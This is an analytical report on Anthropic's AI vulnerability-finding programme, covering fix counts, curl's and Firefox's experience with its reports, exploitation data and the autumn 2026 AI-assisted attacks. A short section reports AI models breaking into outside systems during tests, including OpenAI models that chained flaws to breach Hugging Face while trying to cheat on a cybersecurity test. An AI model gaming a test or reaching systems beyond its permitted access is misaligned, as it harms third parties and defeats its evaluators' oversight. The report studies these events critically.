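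Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion. It probably marks an entry "fixed" only when it reveals the details, and its policy at the time was generally to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing them in full. This delay can't explain the whole gap, because the 421 patches from September were all more than 45 days old by 2 November, and the ledger should therefore have shown around 400 fixes. Anthropic was apparently also slow to update the ledger. Garrity found other inconsistencies in September, such as 70 CVEs in one of Anthropic's lists and 82 in another.

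The best available figure for fixes is 629, but outsiders can't check much of it. They can read the code change for a revealed entry in the project it names, but for most of the 412 unrevealed entries, the ledger doesn't name the project. The figure could be too low, because Anthropic relies on Claude to find patches that maintainers released without an advisory, and Claude may miss some. It could also overstate the programme's effect, because Anthropic counts any patch released after its report, even if the maintainer wrote it in response to someone else's report of the same flaw.

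The press made the fix rate look lower by dividing the 217 known fixes by the number of candidates. Poireault put the share of findings fixed at less than 0.5%, although 217 out of 37,966 is 0.57%. More importantly, maintainers never heard about most of those candidates. Of the findings reported to them, 12.4% have a known fix, which is low enough on its own to support much of Garrity's criticism.

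### What the ledger can prove

VulnCheck describes the 7,349 ledger entries as findings that Anthropic has "made public". Most entries contain only a hash, some dates, a status and a severity rating, without the name of the software or a description of the flaw.

Anthropic uses a standard function, SHA-3-512, to compute each hash from a file. The file includes the project, the version of the code, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings so far and a second hash, which identifies the program that demonstrates the flaw. Nobody can work backwards from the published hash to the file, and changing a single letter in the file would produce a completely different hash.

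If the file that Anthropic releases when the disclosure window ends matches the hash, the company must have written that exact text by the time the hash became public. This stops the company from reading about somebody else's discovery in October and claiming to have found it in June.

However, a matching hash doesn't prove that the date in the ledger is correct. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or published the hash. To confirm when an entry appeared, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved at that time. Garrity noticed that the stated reveal dates didn't match the days the findings actually appeared, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by then, in large batches.

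Nor can it show that Claude found the flaw without human help, or that nobody else had found it earlier.

The ledger gives outsiders some protection against selective publication. Anthropic has committed to never removing a hash, so the entry for a withdrawn finding stays visible, and people with older copies of the ledger could tell if Anthropic removed one. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the hash and the date, and never learn what the claim was or why the company dropped it. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. More than 30,000 candidates have no entry, so nobody will be able to check later whether they existed or what became of them.

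Outsiders can still read the full details of only a small share of the reported flaws. By 2 November, about 95 of the 230 CVE records were public on the dashboard, and more than a third of those concerned three projects: wolfSSL, LibreOffice and the remote-desktop software FreeRDP. Garrity noted in June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that the ledger was missing CVE-2026-4747, the best-known flaw of the launch. Anthropic has since added an entry for it, fixing at least one embarrassing gap.

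### What the public record leaves out

The dashboard covers only open-source software. Anthropic says its partners have found far more flaws in their own products, but outsiders can inspect almost none of that work.

In May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That is more fixes in one release than the ledger shows for all open-source projects together, so a count based on the ledger can miss many fixes.

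In October, Anthropic announced a much larger number, saying that Glasswing had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, The Hacker News reported. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found 5,500 up to October. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) put the Glasswing figure at more than 100,000. Anthropic said that more than 33,000 of the verified flaws had so far been rated high or critical. It said it had survey data from only some partners and expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher".

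The 129,000 is the weakest of Anthropic's major figures. It rests on partners' answers to an Anthropic survey, with no ledger, no review by outside firms and no count of how many of the flaws the partners fixed. Partners may also have defined "verified" differently. The multiplier used to scale up their answers is weaker still, because partners with many findings may have been more likely to respond, which would exaggerate the total. The 129,000 could still be right, since large companies have enormous amounts of code. They can also repair their own products without waiting for a volunteer to reply.

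In three weeks, companies using Anthropic's scanning product based on Claude Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed in the main programme by November. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. Opus 4.7 is a public model, so these repairs aren't evidence for the value of restricted access. Anthropic has also said that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but it hasn't published a list of those either.

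There are no newer totals for the open-source work, and the EconoTimes article of 30 November still gives 5,087 reports and 629 patches. The only relevant news since the dashboard's last update is Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), dated 16 November, which acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the company's 90-day deadline without publication. Garrity had already counted ten overdue findings in June. Anthropic is giving the maintainers another 30 days and will then publish the reports on the dashboard, starting on 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026) observed in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Once the reports are public, outsiders will be able to examine a large group of flaws that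 Anthropic considers serious and maintainers haven't fixed, and to ask the maintainers why.

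## What do the people who receive the reports say?

Most maintainers and security teams who have commented publicly agree that AI tools now find real bugs. They complain that the tools label too many minor bugs as vulnerabilities and that reports arrive faster than people can deal with them. Companies that pay staff to handle reports tend to be happier than open-source projects with small teams.

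The fullest account comes from Daniel Stenberg of curl, which has an estimated 30 billion installations. People have tested curl so thoroughly that any new tool has less to find there than in ordinary software. Mythos's results on curl are therefore a poor guide to how it performs elsewhere, but they are more useful for seeing what happens to a report after it arrives.

### curl's first Mythos report

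Stenberg had reason to be wary of AI. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reported that Stenberg ended curl's payments for vulnerability reports in January because of a flood of low-quality AI-generated ones. From about March, the reports were good, but there were still far too many. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, called this "high quality chaos".

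Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed a contract for access and waited weeks, then agreed to let someone who already had the model run the scan. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, almost all of them real.

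Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws at a more advanced level than the tools he already had. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He acknowledged that those tools had been run on curl first, when there were more easy bugs to find, and that Mythos might do better on other code.

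Others soon found many flaws in curl beyond the short list from Mythos. The next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, including one from 2001. Four were of medium severity and the rest were low. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributed the discoveries to a community effort that followed the Mythos result.

By summer, the maintainers were exhausted. They stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July and used the time to review new features, improve the website and take holidays. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. When it ended, he didn't know whether attackers had benefited from it, but he thought it unlikely.

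On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. The next day, after AISLE had searched the code too, he posted "Mythos: 0 Aisle: 29". *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes both posts. The 29 were reports that curl's team had not finished reviewing, and AISLE's own final count was six CVEs. AISLE still clearly won, but by much less than the posted score suggests.

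### One serious flaw and 45 minor reports

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws found in curl in a long time, which Anthropic had discovered with a new scanning service for open-source projects. To exploit it, a malicious server pauses an upload from curl, sends part of a reply and then cancels the transfer. curl frees the memory that held its record of the transfer but keeps a pointer to it. During the final clean-up, curl can download data from the server into that memory. curl then follows an address stored there, which the server has just overwritten, and runs whatever code the attacker has chosen.

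The security team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high, the second-highest of its four severity levels. The project had published only two others at that level since 2021. The team brought the next release forward by two weeks to deliver the fix. In his post about the flaw, Stenberg called the report and the working demonstration "awesome". He also thought a successful attack would be extremely difficult, because the upload has to be about 135 KB and the attacker has to predict a memory layout that varies between systems. An attempt is more likely to cause a crash.

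According to the Mythos report in May, the scan had covered HTTP/2, the protocol involved, and found no memory-safety flaws. Unless the bug entered curl's code later, the scan missed it. Stenberg's verdict in May fairly described that one scan, but Anthropic's later work on curl was more useful than the scan suggested.

Reports from everyone else also kept coming. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from 26 October, people should report flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, and curl would keep only high and critical ones private. He wrote of the change, "We aim to not drown." Over 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity.

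Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help judge the reports and improve the fixes. Whenever curl announces a fix, researchers with AI tools already search for similar mistakes nearby, and they can now do this before the release. Attackers also get slightly more time to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix, a drawback Stenberg accepted. The flood of reports led to this added risk, which counts of flaws found don't include. He would have liked to ignore low-severity flaws altogether, but if curl refused to issue a CVE number for one, someone else would issue it through the CVE programme's appeals process.

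In late October, a curl maintainer enrolled the project in Anthropic's scanning service. The first batch of reports arrived on 5 November, in an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the team worked through them. The table compares the team's verdicts on these reports with those on earlier ones.

| 2026 | Source of the reports | Claimed vulnerabilities | Outcome |
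|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 low-severity vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug, 3 false alarms |
| August | AISLE | 29 | 6 vulnerabilities, by AISLE's count |
| September | Anthropic's scanner | 1 | 1 high-severity vulnerability |
| November | Anthropic's scanner | 45 | 5 low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

The completely wrong report identified correct code in curl as vulnerable. Applying its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

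Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) were real problems, close to the 94.2% true positive rate on Anthropic's dashboard. But curl's team judged only five of the 45 (11%) to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic can therefore be right that nearly all its findings are real, even when a maintainer is right to complain that nearly all the findings reported as vulnerabilities are not vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium, so it hadn't inflated severity in the usual sense of rating moderate flaws as critical. Its mistake was to call most of the findings vulnerabilities at all. Stenberg noted that human reporters also struggle to judge what counts as a vulnerability. AI tools add to the difficulty by trying strange combinations of curl's options that real applications are unlikely to use, and then reporting whatever goes wrong. The label matters because a confirmed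 vulnerability needs a CVE and a security advisory, and people who use curl then have to act on it.

In this batch, 80% of the reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl earlier in the year. Part of the difference is because the curl team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but was prepared to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, though most of the fixes still took human effort. Eleven of the bugs remained open on 18 November.

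Across the reports in the table, Anthropic claimed 51 vulnerabilities, and curl's team confirmed seven. That 14% success rate is poor, but the September flaw probably mattered more to curl's users than the other 50 claims combined.

### What Stenberg likes about AI tools

Stenberg's criticism of Mythos is better known than his consistent praise for AI tools in general. In the same May post, he wrote that these tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. They can detect when code contradicts its own comments, check it against the rules of a network protocol, and examine versions for systems that the maintainers can't test. He warned that projects that don't use them leave the flaws for attackers to find.

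Some opponents of AI tell Stenberg to ignore the "slop". He replies that a vulnerability is just as dangerous to users if an AI found it. He also rejects that word, because invented reports have practically disappeared since spring and most of the remaining reports are accurate. AI tools now often supply a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be a hard part of a reporter's job. His main complaint about the writing is that it's too long. In curl's disclosure policy, the maintainers ask people to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in massive AI-generated explanations.

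Stenberg has praised AISLE the most. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credited the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has found in curl. AISLE's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code. Anthropic has also sent suggested patches, but AISLE has worked on the code alongside curl's maintainers for longer. Stenberg also praised the skilled people behind AISLE's tools.

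By November 2026, curl's team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in the project's entire history up to mid-May. Some of the increase may come from more searching rather than better tools, but Stenberg has no doubt that the fixes make users safer.

### Firefox

The reports on Firefox led to many more fixes for serious flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Opus 4.6, an earlier public model, to find 22 vulnerabilities in the browser's code in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

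The model found the first bug in about 20 minutes. One Anthropic researcher confirmed it in a separate copy of Firefox, and two others checked it again before the team sent Mozilla a report and a suggested patch. By then, the model had found another 50 inputs that crashed Firefox. A Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic and, after looking at a few more confirmed cases, encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without checking each one.

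Anthropic eventually sent 112 reports, so about one in five was a vulnerability. That rate isn't far above the 11% in curl's November batch, yet Mozilla had asked for more reports. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, the Firefox team trusted the reports because they came with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed patch. An engineer who can reproduce a crash by opening a file can confirm it without relying on the model's account. The curl reports also included ways to reproduce the problems, but curl's team still had to decide whether each one mattered for security. Mozilla also has far more paid engineers, and 14 high-severity flaws are a much better return on their time than five minor ones.

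Anthropic said the 271 vulnerabilities found in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview were over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. The comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic's researchers did the earlier search in two weeks, while Mozilla, which knows its own code, did the later one. Anthropic also gave no severity ratings for the 271, so it isn't clear how many were as serious as the 14.

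Mozilla often groups many memory bugs under a single CVE number, so its security advisory could have far fewer than 271 entries even if 271 bugs were repaired. Counting the entries therefore won't settle whether the figure is right. A list of the individual bugs, with Mozilla's severity rating for each, would be much better evidence.

### False alarms at Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare

Companies that scan their own products have also described how much of the output is wrong. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks had a false positive rate of about 30% across its products. The rate fell as the company gave the models more information about the systems they were searching.

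Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with the 5 to 10 it usually finds in a month. About 30% of the reports were false alarms, which is acceptable for a company with a security team when the models find that many real bugs. That rate isn't for Mythos alone, because the company was also using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Anthropic says Cloudflare's team considered its false positive rate better than human testers', but gives no number for either. Most of the bugs Cloudflare found were below high severity, but fixing them could still help, especially since researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the models increasingly able to combine minor flaws into a working attack.

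Cisco was harsher about raw results, warning in guidance quoted by Axios that models' claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Its researchers got better results when they required the model to make claims that a program could check, and then had the model check them, than when they told it to be careful. Cisco's later error rate, under 3%, was for results that AI and people had already checked.

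These rates can't be ranked against each other, because they depend on what counts as a correct finding and how much checking came first. In curl's November batch, the false positive rate was 9% if an ordinary bug counts as a correct finding and 89% if only a vulnerability does. Outsiders learn very little about a model from a rate that a company publishes without these details.

### The work after a report arrives

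A model can search code all night at little cost, but a person has to spend time checking each report and writing a fix that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic accepts this argument. It wrote in May that finding flaws had become vastly easier, that human capacity was now the bottleneck, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down for this reason.

Maintainers of other large projects describe the same pressure. In May, Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Poireault wrote that different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Because the list is private, researchers can't see whether someone has already reported a flaw. curl's public reports avoid this problem for minor flaws.

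The OpenSSL team told the same reporter that the security reports and enquiries it receives had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. A maintainer of the image software ImageMagick estimated that just reading and understanding a security report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour. At that pace, 70 messages would take 35 to 70 hours a month, not counting any fixes, though the real figure may be lower because some of the messages are only enquiries.

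Accounts differ on whether bad reports are still a large part of the problem. Christopher Robinson, the chief security architect at the Open Source Security Foundation, told Poireault that maintainers now struggle mainly with relevant findings, which agrees with Stenberg's experience. The foundation has received money from Anthropic, but Stenberg had no such reason to praise the tools. However, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that slop hits large projects hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. curl may get fewer bad reports than other projects because it no longer pays for reports.

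Some companies, like volunteers, struggle to fix the vulnerabilities that AI finds. Quincy Castro, the head of security at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks with access to leading models had found vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix. Chainguard runs a programme to help repair open-source software, so companies with this problem are potential customers.

In curl's case, at least, most of the load came from reporters other than Anthropic. The project received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI, and the Anthropic reports that Stenberg described account for only 51 of them. He thought that if Anthropic had not sent the November batch, someone else would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. Slower reporting gives a maintainer time to recover, but an attacker with a similar tool can still find the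 flaws.

### GitHub's pilot

In November, GitHub and its owner Microsoft published the results of a different approach, a pilot in which they did much of the checking before a maintainer saw anything. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, reported that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, including ImageMagick and the networking library Netty.

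*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, described how Microsoft and GitHub prepared reports for open-source maintainers. A Microsoft model first scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed the remaining problems by hand and worked out how to fix them, spending about two days on each project. The ImageMagick maintainer said these reports saved a lot of time. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that repairs depended on how much time the maintainers had.

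By 15 November, the six projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws. That 56% is hard to compare with the 12% for Anthropic's open-source reports, because Anthropic counts only fixes that it knows a project has released. Two other AI-assisted programmes also publish the number of fixes that maintainers have added to their code. In one, the security firm Trail of Bits has reported potential bugs in 70 codebases. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes the other, Microsoft's work on the Linux kernel.

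| Programme | Reports | Fixed in the project's code | Fixed in a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft's pilot | 99 | 55 (56%) | 14 (14%) |
| Microsoft's Linux kernel reports | 59 | 38 (64%) | – |
| The security firm's 70 codebases | 2,036 | 466 (23%) | – |
| Anthropic's open-source reports | 5,087 | – | 629 (12%) |

GitHub's pilot is barely ahead of Anthropic on released fixes, though the gap may widen as the other 41 fixes reach users. The six projects also weren't a random sample, since all had received money from a GitHub fund for open-source security. The figures are encouraging evidence that careful checking helps, but they don't prove that it caused the higher repair rate.

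The pilot gives a rough estimate of the labor needed to spare maintainers the first round of work. A team of seven spent two days on each of six projects, so checking 99 reports took at most 84 person-days. At the same rate, checking all 5,087 of Anthropic's reports would take about 4,300 person-days, or roughly 17 people working for a year. Volunteers could not do that much work, but a company that committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model could afford to pay for it.

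## Has anyone measured the net effect on attacks?

The net effect is unknown because nobody has estimated how many attacks would have happened without AI models. Researchers have counted how many of the flaws found with AI were later used in attacks, and how many serious flaws large organisations publish each month. Government agencies have described a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

The figures suggest that attacks through newly found flaws did not surge in the months after Glasswing's launch. AI-assisted attacks increased in the autumn, but they mostly used old flaws.

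### How often attackers use flaws found with AI

VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws with evidence of use in real attacks. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, searched it for 1,061 flaws found with AI, taken from Berkeley's list and his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), compared with about 1.4% of all vulnerabilities. Garrity therefore concluded that attackers are no more likely to use a flaw because AI found it.

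The two rates aren't quite comparable. The 1.4% comes from dividing the 495 flaws that entered the catalogue in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, according to the full version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Without them, the general rate falls to about 1.0%. That matches an earlier report by VulnCheck (2026), which found that attackers had used 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year. With only 14 cases, the true rate for flaws found with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the data fit Garrity's conclusion but would also fit a rate twice as high as normal.

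The study also found that the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of its use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Attackers may be getting faster, but when organisations publish far more flaws than before, the flaws attackers use will tend to be newer even if attackers work at the same speed. About 200 flaws were used within 31 days of publication, close to the comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

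VulnCheck's totals suggest that the number of exploited flaws was growing slowly, although according to the summary of a podcast interview with Garrity (Open Source Security, 2026), it wasn't growing year over year. The catalogue gained 884 flaws in 2025 and 495 in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of CVEs grew by 45% over the same period, so the share that attackers used fell.

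It is early to draw conclusions from this. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) pointed out that Glasswing started only in April, and that Microsoft and OpenAI unveiled their own bug-hunting systems in May. If evidence of an attack typically takes 80 days to appear, the study could have caught few attacks on flaws these programmes found.

Garrity's November figure covers only the flaws credited to Anthropic. Attackers had used 2 of the 442, or 0.45%, and VulnCheck presented this under the heading "The Danger Narrative Isn't Adding Up". At the usual rate of 1%, attackers would have used four or five. The difference could easily be luck, since at that rate they would use two or fewer out of 442 about one time in five. Many of the flaws were also recent, so attackers had had less time to use them.

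Even if the low rate holds up, it has two possible explanations. Maintainers may have fixed the flaws, and users installed the fixes, before attackers could exploit them, in which case the model did what Anthropic promised. Or the flaws may have been so minor that no attacker would have used them, in which case finding them protected hardly anyone. The five low-severity vulnerabilities in curl's November batch seem to fit the second explanation, while the high-severity one from September seems closer to the first.

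VulnCheck's heading also addresses the wrong claim. Anthropic warned about what attackers could do if they had a model like Mythos Preview. The 442 are flaws that Anthropic or its collaborators found, and maintainers generally heard about them before attackers did, so attackers would rarely use them even if Anthropic's warning were entirely correct. Testing the warning would require data on the flaws that attackers find with AI, which attackers don't publish.

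A flaw in the message-passing software Apache ActiveMQ shows how hard it is to assign credit or blame. VulnCheck reports that a researcher, Naveen Sunkavally, found it with Claude's help and that attackers have since used it. Without his work, the flaw might have gone undiscovered for years, in which case finding it led to the attacks. Or an attacker might have found it that summer and used it in secret, with no patch available, and the attacks would have been worse. The catalogue can't distinguish these cases because its entry would be the same in both.

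The catalogue is also a rough measure of harm, because it counts a flaw that attackers tried once the same as one they used to break into thousands of companies. Which flaws it lists depends on who is watching for attacks. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against its decoy computers, and the US government's catalogue listed only 12 of those 61. Counting exploited flaws also misses attackers who log in with a stolen password, because they don't need a vulnerability.

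### Five times as many serious flaws

Epoch AI (2026) has continued its count of high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the record for one month was about 490. The organisations published around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July, five times the old record. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft alone fixed 622 vulnerabilities in its July update, three times its previous record of 206, set the month before. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) lists 418 fixes for August, including one for a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting.

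The count still can't separate the effect of better models from that of more people looking for flaws. A rise in CVEs also doesn't mean that software has become worse, because most of the flaws were there already. Whether publishing them makes people safer depends largely on how many users install the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company running software with a hidden flaw has a 1% chance of a break-in through it over the next year. Publishing a patch removes this risk for companies that install it. For the rest, the risk rises to 5%, because attackers can study the patch. The average risk afterwards is the share of companies without the patch multiplied by 5%:

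- if 90% install the patch, the average risk falls from 1% to 0.5%;
- if 60% install it, the average risk doubles to 2%.

The break-even point is 80%, so the same 2,500 CVEs could make browsers that update themselves safer while putting hospital equipment that people are afraid to restart at greater risk.

The break-even point also depends on the attackers. If their models can find the hidden flaw, the risk of leaving it alone might be 4% instead of 1%. Publishing the patch then helps as long as more than 20% of companies install it. This is the best argument for Glasswing's hurry, and it gets stronger as attackers' models improve. But it relies on a forecast about attackers that the CVE count can't confirm.

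Installation rates are not encouraging. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, though some of the others presumably update quickly without one. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had urged organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which they would have to install many fixes in a short time.

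### The attacks of autumn 2026

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has given the clearest account of what attackers are doing. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September there was still no rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record number of patches. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws.

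Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), concerned software frameworks that let an AI model plan and carry out an attack largely by itself. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the most prominent of these frameworks, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

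The two November statements can both be right, because the first was about vulnerabilities and the second was about attacks that used nothing new. The NCSC gave the examples of a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, which AI can find in minutes after they have gone unnoticed for years. Weaknesses like these are usually mistakes in how one organisation set up its own systems. They don't get a CVE number, so Garrity's exploitation rates could stay flat while such attacks multiplied.

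The size of the rise is unclear, because the NCSC gave no figure in the passages that Martin reported. The frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect, so defenders probably recognise these attacks more readily than quieter ones. And if criminals have switched to AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, AI-assisted attacks can rise faster than attacks as a whole.

The NCSC's account does not tie the attacks to Mythos Preview or to flaws that Glasswing found. The agency named six frameworks and said that attackers run them with cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers. The resellers may well be selling access to closed commercial models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Garrity reported that attackers had broken into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and collected login details, probably for OpenAI and Claude. But those logins would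 normally give access to the companies' public models, not the restricted ones.

Defensive tools in a broader sense are partly to blame. The frameworks were originally for red teams, the specialists whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weak points. Their publishers presumably expected them to help defenders. Most of the organisations now harmed by the frameworks never used them.

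The NCSC believes good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. That suggests a limit on what bug-finding programmes could have achieved this autumn, since repairing every flaw in Linux would not have removed a forgotten key. The repairs may still have prevented other attacks that would have used some of those flaws.

### Break-ins by the developers' own models

Some break-ins are much easier to attribute because the developers' own models carried them out. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI says they chained at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

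Anthropic then reported that its models had compromised outside companies' systems several times during tests, though without finding or using any complex vulnerabilities. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems over the summer. Martin reported that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Any claim that such models help defenders should be weighed against these break-ins. The break-ins would not have happened if the companies hadn't built and tested such models, so the baseline is zero, which is rare in this subject. They count against the decision to build the models and the way the companies ran their tests, but they provide little evidence about who should have access, since they could have happened even if Glasswing had no partners.

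Thousands of repaired flaws can't be compared directly with a few break-ins, because nobody knows how many break-ins the repairs prevented. The number could be quite low if most of those flaws would never have attracted an attacker.

### Who gains from wider access?

Because so little has been measured, people argue from how attackers and defenders behave. Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it before release. He also says that a skilled team of attackers can already get into almost any organisation without AI, and that defenders have more reason to adopt new tools quickly because they are losing.

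Saxe would therefore make the strongest closed models widely available, while developers monitor their use and block abuse. Saxe argues that attackers will avoid closed models because they are monitored, and will use open ones, which are only a few months behind, so restricting the closed models would mainly hold back defenders. Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open models, because otherwise much of the world will run Chinese ones, but this argument is more about supply chains than bug-finding.

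The autumn attacks support part of this, since attackers did use open models, which a restriction on Mythos Preview doesn't affect. But the existence of illegal resellers suggests that monitoring closed models is harder than Saxe assumes. And if skilled attackers could already get in anywhere, the damage from AI will instead come from the number of attacks and from less skilled people joining in, which is roughly what the NCSC describes.

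Garrity also thinks that access to advanced models currently favours defenders. He gives this judgement at the end of the study, but his data don't test it because he has no figures comparing defenders with and without access.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, disagrees about the near term. An attacker knows at once whether an exploit has worked, and an AI system can keep trying until it does. Defenders often get no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the business. A person therefore has to approve each step, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

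Saxe and Chismon are partly talking about different jobs. Checking code before release is safe to automate and often has a clear result, such as a crash, but changing the settings of a running hospital network is not safe to automate. Glasswing mostly helps with the first job, and the autumn attacks exploited failures in the second. In its annual report, the NCSC takes a longer view than Chismon and expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, because they own the systems and can change them, but it says this requires investment and is "not a given".

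#### Organisations that can't keep up

Murphy and Stone argue that the usual debate overlooks most companies. Large technology firms can respond to better attackers by spending more on defence, but "trailing-edge" organisations run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because robbing them wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time, but it will be if AI makes attacks cheap enough.

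They build on a 2019 model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who asked what happens when both sides invest more. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose a system has 10 flaws, an attacker finds each with probability *a*, and the defender finds and fixes each with probability *d*. The attacker needs one flaw that the defender missed, so the chance of a break-in is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))¹⁰

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Chance of a break-in |
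|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 99.7% |

When both sides improve equally, attackers gain at first, and defenders gain later as they approach the point where nothing is left to find. The last row shows a trailing-edge organisation, which doesn't improve while its attackers do, so it never reaches the part of the curve where AI helps it.

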